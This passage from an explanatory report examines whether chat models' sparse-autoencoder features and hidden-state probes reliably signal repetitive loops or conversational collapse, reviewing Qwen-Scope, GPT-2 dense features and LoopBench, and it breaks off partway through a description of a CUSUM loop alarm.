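# Do a chat model's internal features reliably show when its text turns repetitive or degenerate?

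## What repetitive text, conversational collapse and sparse features are

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer messages. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each from the text so far, including its own earlier tokens. Sometimes it repeats a word, a phrase or a whole passage without stopping, although nothing in the request called for it. Conversational collapse is a related but slower failure, in which messages lose their content over many turns and become repeated thanks, stock phrases or almost nothing.

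Researchers can examine a model's internals while this happens. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for the token it is processing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and its value at a token measures how strongly it is present there. Many features have short plain-English labels, usually written by another language model, and some of these labels mention repetition. Researchers might therefore try to detect collapse from these features without reading the text.

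In this invented example, a user asks a chat model what to pack for Lisbon in October. The left column gives the reply sentence by sentence. The right column gives the highest value that a feature labeled "repetitive text" reaches in each sentence.

| Reply | Feature value |
|---|---|
| Pack layers, because the evenings cool down quickly. | 0.0 |
| Good shoes will help on the hills. | 0.1 |
| A light jacket is useful, and a light jacket is easy to carry. | 2.3 |
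| A light jacket is useful, and a light jacket is easy to carry. | 7.8 |
| A light jacket is useful, and a light jacket is easy to carry. | 9.1 |

An observer can fairly conclude that the feature rose as the reply got stuck, but anyone who reads the reply can see that it got stuck. The value at the third sentence is more interesting because it has already started to rise while the reply is only clumsy. The feature may have given early warning of a loop, or it may only have registered that "a light jacket" had just appeared twice. If the user had asked for a sentence to be repeated three times, a model correctly following that request could have produced similar values.

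### Kinds of degenerate text

The usual starting point is *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), a study of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues used "degeneration" to mean output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. They had the model continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens and counted a continuation as looping if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, 73.66% of the continuations ended in a loop, compared with 0.28% of human texts. Drawing tokens at random from the model's full probability distribution removed the loops but produced gibberish. They also found that the probability of a phrase rises each time it repeats, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones.

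Newer models loop less often than older ones, but still do. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of 700 long arithmetic problems and recursive puzzles that tend to provoke looping. With extended reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash on 23.4%. A small open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, looped on 62%. The three larger models did not loop at all on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, so these rates are a poor guide to how often models loop in everyday use.

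"Degenerate" covers several kinds of text, which differ in whether the wording repeats and whether the text no longer serves its purpose. All the examples in the table are invented.

| Kind | Example | Does the wording repeat? | Has the text lost its function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim loop | "The museum opens at nine. The museum opens at nine. The museum opens" | Yes | Yes |
| Paraphrase loop | "Let me check that. Perhaps I should verify it. I had better look once more." | Hardly | Yes |
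| Empty formula | "You're most welcome! I'm always glad to assist." | Often, across messages | Yes |
| Incoherent text | "The jacket Tuesdays its harbour under seven polite." | No | Yes |
| Benign repetition | "You asked what to pack for Lisbon. For Lisbon, pack layers." | Yes | No |

*DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small models that read text from images, distinguishes two kinds of verbatim loop. In token-level degeneration, one token dominates the model's predictions, and in sequence-level degeneration, a whole string does. Duan and colleagues similarly distinguish loops of digits from loops of whole statements. They found digit loops in every type of model they tested, but statement loops mostly in reasoning models.

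The paraphrase loop is harder to catch. In some runs, Duan and colleagues saw the model repeat the same few meanings in different words before it started to copy itself word for word. A detector that checks only for identical wording misses that earlier repetition.

When models talk to each other, they typically end up exchanging empty, formulaic phrases. An Alignment Forum post, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, describes one pair that repeated the same polite offer of help ten times, and another conversation that shrank from paragraphs to single words and finally to "[Rest.]". Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied this drift more systematically, in debates between different models and in self-play conversations, where two copies of one model answer each other. Every message in such a conversation can look normal on its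 own, because a reply like "You're most welcome!" is a problem only when it is repeated.

Benign repetition is the biggest problem for anyone building an alarm for degenerate text. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), the release of a large set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives the examples of a model restating the user's question before answering it and copying out the options of a multiple-choice test. Repetition can also be a matter of style rather than a sign of collapse. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a study of "humanized" machine text, includes a story in a child's voice that runs "The grass gets eaten by the bunny. The bunny gets eaten by the fox."

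### Measuring repetition in the text

A text-only baseline is a detector that uses the words alone, without access to the model. Such detectors rely mostly on three measures, each with a quirk that matters later in this report.

The simplest is the share of repeated word sequences, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, used to compare model output with human text. For sequences of n words (n-grams),

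$$\text{rep}_n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of all } n\text{-grams}}$$

For example, "pack a light jacket and pack a light jacket and" has ten words, five of them different, so the share for n=1 is 1 − 5/10 = 0.50. It has nine pairs of neighbouring words, five of them different (pack a, a light, light jacket, jacket and, and pack), so the share for n=2 is 1 − 5/9, or about 0.44.

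The ordinary ten-word phrase "the bag and the coat are by the front door" contains "the" three times, so only eight of its words are different and the share for n=1 is 0.20. All nine pairs are different, so the share for n=2 is zero. With n=1, ordinary prose already gets two fifths of the score of a loop because English uses articles so often. The effect grows with length. Welleck and colleagues found that 49% of the words in human text had already occurred within the previous 128 words. For longer sequences, 43% of the n-grams in their model's continuations were repeats with greedy decoding, compared with 0.5% in human continuations.

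Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless chose n=1 in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, after comparing values of n on text into which they had inserted repetitions. One of their reasons was that longer sequences gave normal text scores too low to be useful, though low scores on normal text seem desirable in a loop detector. Their score also differs from the plain share. It raises each n-gram's frequency to a chosen power, adds up the results for n-grams that occur more than once, and divides by the sum for all n-grams. With a power of one, the sentence about the bag and the coat scores 0.30 and the jacket loop scores 1. The ordinary output of three models, before any intervention, scored between 0.15 and 0.37, so a score of 0.3 does not mean that a third of the text is stuck in a loop.

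Normalised entropy, which Yao and colleagues also report, runs the other way: low values mean repetition. If p is the share of the text that a given word takes up, then

$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum p \log_2 p}{\log_2 N}$$

where the sum runs over the different words and N is the length of the text. A text in which no word occurs twice scores 1, and a text of one word over and over scores 0. The jacket loop scores 0.70 and the ordinary sentence 0.86. It is important that N is the length. With the number of different words in its place, a paragraph pasted five times would score exactly the same as a single copy. Since the measure (at n=1) looks only at word frequencies, it also cannot tell a loop from the same words in scrambled order.

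The compression ratio measures repetition with a file compressor such as gzip, which replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks a lot. Papers define the ratio in opposite ways. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), the formula divides the original size by the compressed size, so high values mean repetition, although the paper's prose describes the inverse. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* divides the compressed size by the original, so high values mean variety, and reports 0.541 for human text.

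Length also affects the compression ratio. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, news articles averaging 452 words had a ratio of 2.62, while the first three sentences of the same articles had a ratio of 2.37. In a conversation, the ratio for the whole transcript can therefore rise merely because the transcript gets longer, and the ratio for each message becomes unstable as the messages get shorter. Windows of fixed length avoid the first problem.

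All three measures miss paraphrase loops and count benign repetition along with the degenerate kind, because none of them takes the task into account. An internal feature would be worth the extra effort if it did better on those two cases.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A model's activation at one layer is a list of a few thousand numbers. A single number is rarely easy to interpret, since it may help represent many unrelated things. SAEs are based on the idea that particular combinations of all the numbers, called directions, carry meaning, and that only a few of the many possible directions are in use at any one token.

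An SAE does its work in two steps. The encoder takes the activation x and computes a value for every feature in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its value and adds everything up, to get back as close to x as it can. In a common form, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the formulas are

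$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here F is the number of features, f_i(x) is the value of feature i, and d_i is its direction. The weights w_i and the offset b_i determine what the feature responds to, c is a constant, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. Training adjusts w_i, b_i, d_i and c to bring the reconstruction close to x. It also penalizes large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero.

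As a toy example, let the activation be (2.3, 1.5) and let the dictionary hold three directions, (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), with c equal to zero. The encoder gives them the values 1, 2 and 0, so the first two features are active and the third is off. The decoder returns 1·(1, 0) + 2·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6), which differs from the activation by 0.1 in each coordinate.

Real dictionaries are much larger. For Qwen3-8B, each activation has 4,096 numbers and the Qwen Team's dictionary has sixteen times as many features, about 65,000. Its encoder uses a TopK rule, which keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied this rule at scale to GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. In the Qwen release k is 50 or 100, so at most about one feature in 650 is active at a token. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reviews other ways to keep the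 number small, such as a learned threshold for each feature, and notes that these designs share a limitation, since each dictionary describes only one layer. The Qwen Team trained a separate SAE for every layer, 36 of them for Qwen3-8B at each setting of k.

Features don't show the part of a model's activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and that part can be large. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, which had up to 34 million features, explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. So the model may carry some internal sign of a collapse in the part the SAE leaves out, even if no feature with a suitable label becomes more active.

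The team trained SAEs on the chat version of only one of the seven Qwen models in the release, Qwen3.5-27B. The other six sets come from base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to hold a conversation. Anyone who applies these SAEs to the chat versions is assuming that the features still apply after the later training.

### Where the labels come from

Training an SAE produces a direction for each feature but no label. To label a feature, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and ask a language model to summarise what those passages have in common. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, call this approach input-based because it describes the text that goes into the model.

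The output-based method compares the feature's direction with the vectors the model uses to score each possible next word, then lists the words whose scores the feature would raise. For ordinary topics, the input-based and output-based methods tend to agree. For example, a food feature is strong on passages about food and raises the scores of words like "food". But the output-based list may show nothing useful for a repetition feature, because the word to repeat depends on the earlier text. That leaves input-based labels, which describe what the model was reading.

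A feature's label also describes only the passages that activate it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues found that features fit their descriptions less well at weaker activations, and that it was harder to measure how reliably a feature responds whenever its supposed subject comes up. Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation "stop" scored highly in an automatic test. If a feature's strongest passages were song refrains, keyword spam and tables of identical entries, "repetitive text" would be a fair summary of them, but nobody would have checked the feature on a chat model that had started repeating itself.

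Researchers can identify "repetition features" without using labels. They can compare each feature's average value on repetitive and ordinary text and keep the features with the largest difference, or they can increase features one at a time and see which ones make the output repeat. The two methods may not find the same features, so the term means little unless the test is stated.

### Four meanings of "the feature indicates repetition"

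Someone who says that a feature indicates repetition may have any of these claims in mind:

- (a) The text so far repeats.
- (b) The model is about to repeat.
- (c) The feature helps to produce the repetition.
- (d) The conversation has gone wrong.

Claim (a) is about the text the model has read, including its own earlier output. It is the easiest claim to establish and the least useful, because a text-only baseline can usually provide the same information with very little computation. It can also be true when the other claims are false. For example, if a user pastes in a report with the same paragraph three times and asks for a clean copy, a repetition feature's activation may rise while the model reads the report, even though the model then writes the paragraph only once.

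Claim (b) is a forecast, so the feature must rise before the onset of repetition, the first token at which the text meets a stated rule for being repetitive. The choice of rule can change whether the feature seems to give early warning. In the Lisbon reply, the feature first rises in the third sentence. Under the rule of Holtzman and colleagues, which requires the text to end with the same phrase three times in a row, the onset comes in the fifth sentence, and the feature looks like an early warning. Under a rule that counts any three-word sequence that occurs twice, the onset falls on the second "a light jacket", which is also in the third sentence, so the feature may not rise before it.

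Claim (c) is about causes, so recording a feature's activity cannot establish it. That requires an intervention, normally steering, in which researchers add the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes, or subtract it, and see whether the output repeats more or less. Templeton and colleagues check separately whether the concept is in the text when a feature is active, which bears on (a), and whether changing the feature changes what the model does, which bears on (c). A feature can pass the first check and fail the second if it responds to the concept but does not affect the output.

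Claim (d) is a judgement about purpose, so someone has to decide what the conversation was for, and no formula for repetition can settle whether (d) is true. If two models wish each other farewell in fresh words for thirty turns, (d) is true but (a) is barely true. When a model recites a nursery rhyme on request, (d) is false even though (a) is true.

In the middle of a verbatim loop, all four claims may well be true at once, so recordings of loops are persuasive but do little to separate the claims. A phrase becomes more probable each time it repeats, so text that already repeats is likely to keep repeating, and a feature that only registered (a) would look like a decent predictor of (b). The observer of the Lisbon reply has a label and five numbers, which give some evidence for (a), but has not yet tested the other three claims.

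## Recording features while a model repeats itself

The Lisbon reply was invented, but the Qwen Team made similar recordings of real loops for *Qwen-Scope*. The team wanted to train its models not to repeat themselves endlessly, so it looked for features that it suspected grow stronger as a model gets stuck in a loop.

### Comparing a token with its own first occurrence

The team began by collecting responses in which a model had fallen into endless repetition spontaneously. It then took each repeated token and compared the feature values at its first and last occurrences. If the token first occurs at position s and last occurs at position t, the change in feature i is

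$$\Delta_i = f_i(x_t) - f_i(x_s)$$

The features with the largest increases became the team's "repetition features".

Comparing two occurrences of the same token removes a source of error, which is difference in topic. If a loop about light jackets were compared with an ordinary reply about train tickets, features for clothing would be stronger in the loop, and a researcher might mistake them for signs of repetition. If "jacket" is compared with "jacket", the clothing features should be active both times and mostly cancel out.

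Several other differences don't cancel. The last occurrence always comes later in the text, so a feature that simply becomes more active later in the text would pass the test, and such features exist. When Gao and colleagues examined SAEs for GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, one of the two most frequently active features was always of this kind. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that Google's Gemma 2 2B has features throughout its layers that track the distance from the start of the text.

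A longer context can also change how a model represents the same material. In the September 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, researchers compared English paragraphs with their French translations. The two versions shared more active features in their last sentences than in their first, while the overlap between unrelated texts shrank. The researchers think the model builds a richer understanding as it reads, though they present the result as preliminary. So the tenth "jacket" in a long packing guide may activate different features from the first, even if the guide never loops.

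Finally, only the last occurrence follows repeated text. The team wanted to study this difference, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the repeated text from the effect of the model being stuck, because the two always occur together in these samples.

### What the curves show

The team plotted one repetition feature and one randomly chosen feature across two responses from Qwen3-8B, one looping and one ordinary. In the looping response, the repetition feature rises sharply around the onset of looping and stays high, while in the ordinary response it stays near zero. The random feature is flat in both.

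Comparison with the ordinary response helps test whether a feature merely grew with position, since such a feature should have risen there too if the response was long enough.

The random feature is a much weaker control. At most about one feature in 650 is active at a token, so a randomly picked feature would look flat in almost any text. Plotting a count of repeated word sequences on the same axis would have been more informative. If that count rose together with the feature being studied, the feature would have added nothing to the text-only baseline.

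The team selected features for being higher at the end of a loop than at the start, so the repetition feature's high value at the end is also unsurprising. The plot adds information about how the value rises. The team had predicted a gradual climb as the repetition continued, but it describes a sharp increase followed by a persistently high value, which sounds more like a step. The first-versus-last comparison cannot distinguish these two patterns because it uses only the ends.

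The team does not say how it decided where the onset was, so a rise "around" the onset does not settle claim (b), that the model is about to repeat.

The same paper has better evidence of this kind for a different fault. Qwen models sometimes switch to Chinese while answering in another language. The team aligned these responses at the first Chinese token and averaged the value of a Chinese-language feature at each position before it. In all five models tested, the average rose gradually and peaked at the switch. The team used pre-activation values, taken before the SAE sets weak features to zero, so a rise could be visible while the feature still counted as off.

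The team shows no averaged plot of this kind for repetition. Such a plot would be harder to interpret because the start of a loop is harder to identify than the first Chinese token in an English answer. The first few words of a second copy already repeat earlier text before anyone could call the text a loop.

The team presents little evidence. Its curves cover one selected feature in one looping response and one ordinary response, and it does not state how many looping responses it collected or how many features it selected. Readers therefore cannot estimate how many loops the feature would detect or how often it would rise in ordinary text.

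### Steering in both directions

After making the recordings, the team steered Qwen3-8B with the features it had found. Amplifying the repetition feature on prompts that normally gave ordinary responses made the output repeat more. Suppressing it on samples prone to repetition made them repeat less than usual. The team tried this at a range of layers and concluded that the link between the feature and endless repetition is causal.

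This is evidence for claim (c), that the feature helps to produce the repetition, but it is less decisive than it sounds because large changes to a model's activations can damage its output in many ways. The team checked for this in the code-switching experiment by subtracting the feature of an irrelevant language, which had almost no effect, but they describe no such check for repetition.

### The same features rise during normal quotation

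The team initially assumed that endless and benign repetition would have different features. This was reasonable, since endless repetition is a collapse of the output and benign repetition is normal behavior.

It tested the assumption on two conversations. In the first, a user asks for a child-friendly explanation of whether "people use time to buy money" and tells the model to repeat the entire request first, which it does. In the second, the model works through a multiple-choice question about periods of American history, restating each option before discussing it. The features the team had found in endless loops were highly active in both conversations, with values above 5 on the highlighted tokens.

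This is the most important result in the study for anyone who hopes to use a feature to detect a collapse, because the features respond even though nothing has gone wrong in either conversation. There is little repetition, since each passage appears once in the user's message and once in the reply. Neither reply would count as a loop under the three-in-a-row rule of Holtzman and colleagues. In the second conversation, the features respond even though the model adds new explanation between the copied options.

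The simplest explanation is that these features respond when the current words match an earlier stretch of text. The team more cautiously suggests that the features capture "a more general notion of repetition".

The evidence is stronger for claim (a), that the text so far repeats. The features respond to repetition in loops, in a requested copy and in an exam answer, as a general repetition detector should.

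Claim (d), that the conversation has gone wrong, is much less well supported. A value of 8 might mean that the model is stuck, or that somebody asked it to read back an address. To tell which, an observer has to know what the user wanted, and that requires reading the conversation. Endless repetition is also much rarer than quotation, so an alarm based on such a feature could easily be false most of the times it goes off.

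The feature could also miss repetitive conversations. If it responds to matching words, its activation should stay fairly low while two models say goodbye for thirty turns in different words each time. The team did not test such conversations, so this is only a prediction.

The two examples show that these features are not exclusive to collapse, but they don't rule out that some other feature is. The team searched for features that rise within loops, which favors features that respond to any kind of repetition. To find a feature specific to collapse, it would be better to compare endless repetition directly with requested repetition and rank the features by the difference, but the team reports no such comparison. A combination of features might also separate the two cases even if no single feature does.

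The release announcement on Alibaba Cloud's website gives a different impression by calling the features behind endless repetition "anomalous activation features". Someone who read only the announcement could reasonably think that a high value is itself a sign of a fault.

### Training against loops without suppressing the feature

To reduce code-switching, the team had penalized the unwanted language's features during fine-tuning, which cut the rate of switching by more than half in most settings. Because of the overlap, it decided against penalizing repetition features in the same way. A model that had learned to keep those features low might become worse at quoting and restating when it should.

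Instead, it used the features to produce bad examples for reinforcement learning. In this training, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. Endless repetition is rare, though. If one answer in a thousand looped and each group had eight answers, only about one group in 125 would contain a loop, so the model would get very little practice in avoiding loops.

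The team therefore generated one answer in every group with the repetition features amplified and the others as usual. The steered answer was likely to loop and score badly, which gave the model a repetitive answer to learn to avoid.

The team first tried using steering to produce good answers. This didn't work well because steering alone could not produce correct multi-step reasoning and could make the text less fluent. Reduced fluency does no harm in bad examples, since the model is learning to avoid them.

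For each of three models, the team measured the share of responses that fell into endless repetition on roughly 10,000 prompts kept out of training. With the steered examples, that share dropped sharply early in training and then fell further to a very low level. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly. The team presents these results as curves, and a separate table gives scores on six tests of general ability. Scores on the two below changed the most consistently. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and MGSM consists of school mathematics problems in several languages.

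| Model | Test | Before | After ordinary training | After training with steered loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | IFEval | 42.29 | 40.10 | 40.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | IFEval | 71.04 | 70.42 | 68.96 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | IFEval | 71.98 | 72.29 | 71.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MGSM | 46.80 | 46.48 | 52.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | MGSM | 70.12 | 70.96 | 72.40 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MGSM | 76.56 | 77.64 | 82.40 |

Training with steered loops improved the mathematics scores of all three models and slightly lowered their IFEval scores. Scores on the other four tests changed by less than one point, except for gains of 2.59 and 1.26 points in the smallest model.

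IFEval is the table's closest test of requested repetition, because "repeat the entire request" is an explicit instruction. Qwen3-8B lost about two points on it with the chosen method and 0.6 points with ordinary training. But in the smallest model, ordinary training lowered the score slightly more, so there is no clear pattern. Because the table has no separate score for quoting or restating, it is unclear whether the chosen method avoids the harm that made the team reject the other method.

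The training result is good news for users of these models, but the team used the features to create loops and never used their values to detect one. A feature could be excellent for creating loops and still be poor at detecting them.

### A base-model dictionary and a chat model

A further complication in the Qwen3-8B results is that the SAEs the team released for this model were trained on its base version. The recordings are labelled "Qwen3-8B" without "Base", and the two benign examples contain the markers that open user and assistant turns. The team seems to have applied a base-model SAE to a chat model, although it does not say so outright. The demo program that accompanies *Qwen-Scope* has separate settings for the model on which the SAE was trained and the model under analysis, so the team evidently had this kind of transfer in mind.

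The steering result is mildly reassuring, since the repetition direction apparently still affects the output of the model that the team steered. A harder problem is that the SAEs may not have learned a feature for a chat model getting stuck. According to Alibaba Cloud, the team trained them on 0.5 billion tokens sampled from the models' pretraining data. That sample presumably contains plenty of song refrains, tables and boilerplate but few examples of such failures, and an SAE is unlikely to learn a feature for something that rarely occurs in its training data.

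The overlap between endless and benign repetition may therefore be partly due to the dictionary. The chat model could represent a collapse separately, but a base-model SAE might divide that representation among other features or leave it out of its reconstruction. Researchers can now check this, because *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduced SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, including some layers of Qwen3-8B. Running the same loops and quotations through both sets of SAEs would show whether the overlap shrinks when the SAEs are trained on the chat model.

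### A repetition feature that is active on a fifth of all tokens

In 2024, before the Qwen features got this name, Gao and colleagues inspected the most frequently active features in several SAEs for GPT-2 small, all trained on the same layer but with different settings, and kept finding a "repetition" feature. Its strongest examples were mostly repetitive text, such as series of dates, chapter numbers, repeated phrases and chess notation.

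But the feature was active on about 20% of tokens. When the researchers looked at random examples instead of the strongest ones, the texts mostly seemed unrelated and impossible to interpret. In a 200-word reply, a feature like this might be active on 40 words even if a reader noticed no repetition.

A high threshold would help, since the strongest activations occurred on repetitive text, but it would also make an early warning unlikely. A loop that is just beginning should produce a moderate value, like the 2.3 in the third sentence of the Lisbon reply, and it is less clear what this feature means at moderate values.

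Researchers call features that are active this often "dense", and for some time many regarded them as noise. Gao and colleagues noticed that the repetition feature always seemed to come with a second feature pointing in nearly the opposite direction. They suspected a training failure in which the second feature served to cancel spurious activations.

Sun and colleagues found a better explanation for such pairs. They counted a feature as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens. In their main experiment, they removed the directions of the dense features from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense features, the new SAE still had dense features. So dense features seem to come from something in the model.

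They also found that dense features tend to form opposite pairs, in both GPT-2 and Gemma. An SAE's feature values cannot be negative, so it needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. GPT-2's "repetition" feature may therefore be one end of a scale on which most tokens have some position. That would explain the 20%, although nobody has shown what the scale measures.

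The meaning of some dense features also changes with context. Sun and colleagues studied one pair of opposite features that seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They steered the model along this pair and used a language model to judge which side each continuation resembled. The judge labeled 4.3% of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, and 71.1% when given examples from other texts. Such a feature would look uninterpretable in a random sample even if it did something definite in each text. Whether GPT-2's repetition feature works this way is unknown.

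Sun and colleagues identified several classes of dense feature, including ones for position in the text, parts of speech and the first letter of the next word, but none for repetition. They explained fewer than half of the dense features they found, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of several sparser ones. In Anthropic's April 2025 *Circuits Updates*, researchers examined the ten densest features in a related kind of dictionary with 30 million features. They found plausible interpretations for six, many of which concerned low-level details such as commas and line breaks.

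The Qwen feature looks more specific to repetition than the one in GPT-2, based on one ordinary response throughout which it stayed near zero. The team does not report how often its repetition features are active across a large sample of ordinary text, which is how the problem in GPT-2 was found.

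## Classifiers on hidden states, and whether the signal comes before the loop

The Qwen Team examined individual features. Other researchers train a probe on the whole activation, often called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labeled examples to predict a property from an activation. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Because a probe doesn't need an SAE, it can detect signs of a loop that an SAE's features miss, but its weights come with no explanation of what it has detected.

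Duan and colleagues trained probes to recognize loops and then used one kind of probe to forecast them, so their study directly tests claim (b), that the model is about to repeat itself.

### How the study provoked loops

The 700 problems, called LoopBench, cover seven tasks with 100 problems each. Three tasks require long calculations by hand, such as a square root to hundreds of decimal places. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, finding routes through a grid with obstacles, and two kinds of logic puzzle. In one puzzle, 30 people stand in a circle and each claims that exactly two of the next three are lying. GPT-5 wrote the problems, and the instructions tell the model solving them to show every step.

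An answer counts as a digit loop if it contains a repeating stretch of digits longer than 500 tokens. The researchers chose this limit because they had capped the required precision at 500 digits, so any longer repetition should be a fault. But one of their sample problems asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. A model that writes one token per digit would be counted as looping for giving that answer, so the examples of loops can include benign repetition.

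How often statement loops, which repeat whole sentences, occur depends heavily on temperature. A higher temperature makes the model's choice of tokens more random. The table gives the share of LoopBench problems that led to a statement loop at three temperatures for four reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

| Model | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 |
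|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.4% | 44.9% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.1% | 37.1% | 2.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 33.4% | 13.4% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.3% | 10.4% | 2.1% |

Digit loops are more stubborn. In Phi-4-reasoning they became more common between the lowest and highest temperatures, rising from 19.7% to 38.9%.

### What changes inside a loop

Duan and colleagues tracked the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and zero when the model is certain of one. This measure is different from the entropy of a text's word frequencies. In their plots for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B, next-token entropy drops sharply toward zero when a loop begins, while the probability of the most likely token jumps.

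*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes a slower change. The model's predictions look relatively normal at the start of a loop, and its confidence grows as the text repeats. The two accounts may differ partly because they mark the start of a loop at different points, since one extra copy of a passage is enough to make the next copy more probable.

The same paper has a small experiment relevant to detecting loops before they start. Its researchers trained a model on a synthetic reasoning task in which one training example in 1,000 went back and forth between two points. These examples were too rare to noticeably affect the model early in an answer. But once the model had made one round trip, another became more likely, and the probability approached 1 as the loop continued. If real loops start this way, the first round trip happens by chance, and there may be little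 to detect before it.

Duan and colleagues also compared the activations of identical tokens, such as a "But" that opens a paragraph, from one cycle of a loop to the next. In the later cycles, the cosine similarity between these activations came close to 1, the value for two vectors that point in exactly the same direction, and the distance between them fell almost to zero. The activations of repeated tokens in ordinary reasoning stayed further apart.

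The researchers conclude that a loop is a distinct internal state, but the repeated text alone could explain their finding. A model computes its activations from the text, and late in a loop the recent text is word for word the same as one cycle earlier. Nearly identical input should give nearly identical activations, whether or not the model is "stuck" in any further sense.

### What 99% accuracy proves

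The researchers trained probes to distinguish activations inside loops from activations in normal reasoning. For digit loops they used the activation at a single token, and for statement loops the average activation over a sentence. They tried a linear probe, a support vector machine and a small neural network. Accuracy ranged from 0.991 to 0.998 on the two main models and from 0.952 to 1.000 on ten further models.

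The text of the two classes is plainly different, so these numbers are weaker evidence that looping has an internal signature than they seem.

The researchers assigned the labels using a rule about the text, so a short program applying that rule to the transcript would score 1.000 without access to the model.

Single sentences from loops also have a characteristic vocabulary. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-32B gets stuck on a passage that includes "I'm at a loss. Both scenarios are valid." A classifier that only counted words might learn to recognize such sentences, but Duan and colleagues report no text-only baseline for their probes.

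The split between training and test data also matters, and the paper does not describe it. If a loop contains 40 copies of a sentence and a random 80% of all sentences go into the training set, about 32 copies would land there and eight in the test set. By the paper's measurements, the activations of late copies are almost identical, so the probe could get those eight right by memorizing the other 32. Keeping all the sentences from one problem in the same set would prevent this.

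Clear-cut examples also make the task easier. For *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), reviewers judged 81 model outputs without knowing what the automatic loop detectors had found. The first two judgments matched on only 69 outputs (85%), and a third settled the rest. The sample deliberately mixed tight loops, looser ones and outputs that no detector had flagged, so agreement on everyday outputs could well be higher. Still, a probe that is right 99.8% of the time was probably tested on few borderline cases.

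The probe results show that a simple classifier can detect whether a single activation, or the average over one sentence, came from a loop. That supports claim (a), that the text so far repeats, and such a classifier could serve as a monitor that needs little compute. Supporting claim (b) would require a signal from before the loop starts.

### Circling before the wording repeats

Duan and colleagues looked for such a signal by averaging the final-layer activations over each sentence of a looping transcript and sorting the sentences into 200 clusters. In the cases they plot, the transcript starts cycling through the same few clusters well before it repeats itself word for word. One cluster from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B contains "Wait, let me think differently." and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem. Let me check again."

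These paraphrase loops are the paper's most interesting evidence for an early sign, but it plots only a handful of transcripts, all of which ended in loops. Normal work on a hard puzzle also repeats the same kinds of step, such as trying a case, finding a contradiction and trying another. It is hard to know how unusual the cycling is without the same plots for transcripts that ended well.

A reader could also notice this stage in the text. The researchers compared 50 looping and 50 ordinary samples and counted words such as "But" and "Wait", which tend to open a new attempt. These words were most frequent just before the repetition began, and they also received unusually high attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens). A running count of "Wait" and "But" would therefore be an obvious text-only alternative to the probe, as would a separate language model that compares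 the meanings of recent sentences.

### An alarm that adds up small signs

The researchers turned their linear probe into an alarm for statement loops. They left out digit loops because long calculations often require repeated digits. For each sentence i, the probe gives a score x_i, which is positive when the sentence looks more like part of a loop. A single high score could be a fluke, so they used the cumulative sum (CUSUM) algorithm, a standard method for spotting a lasting change in a series:

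$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

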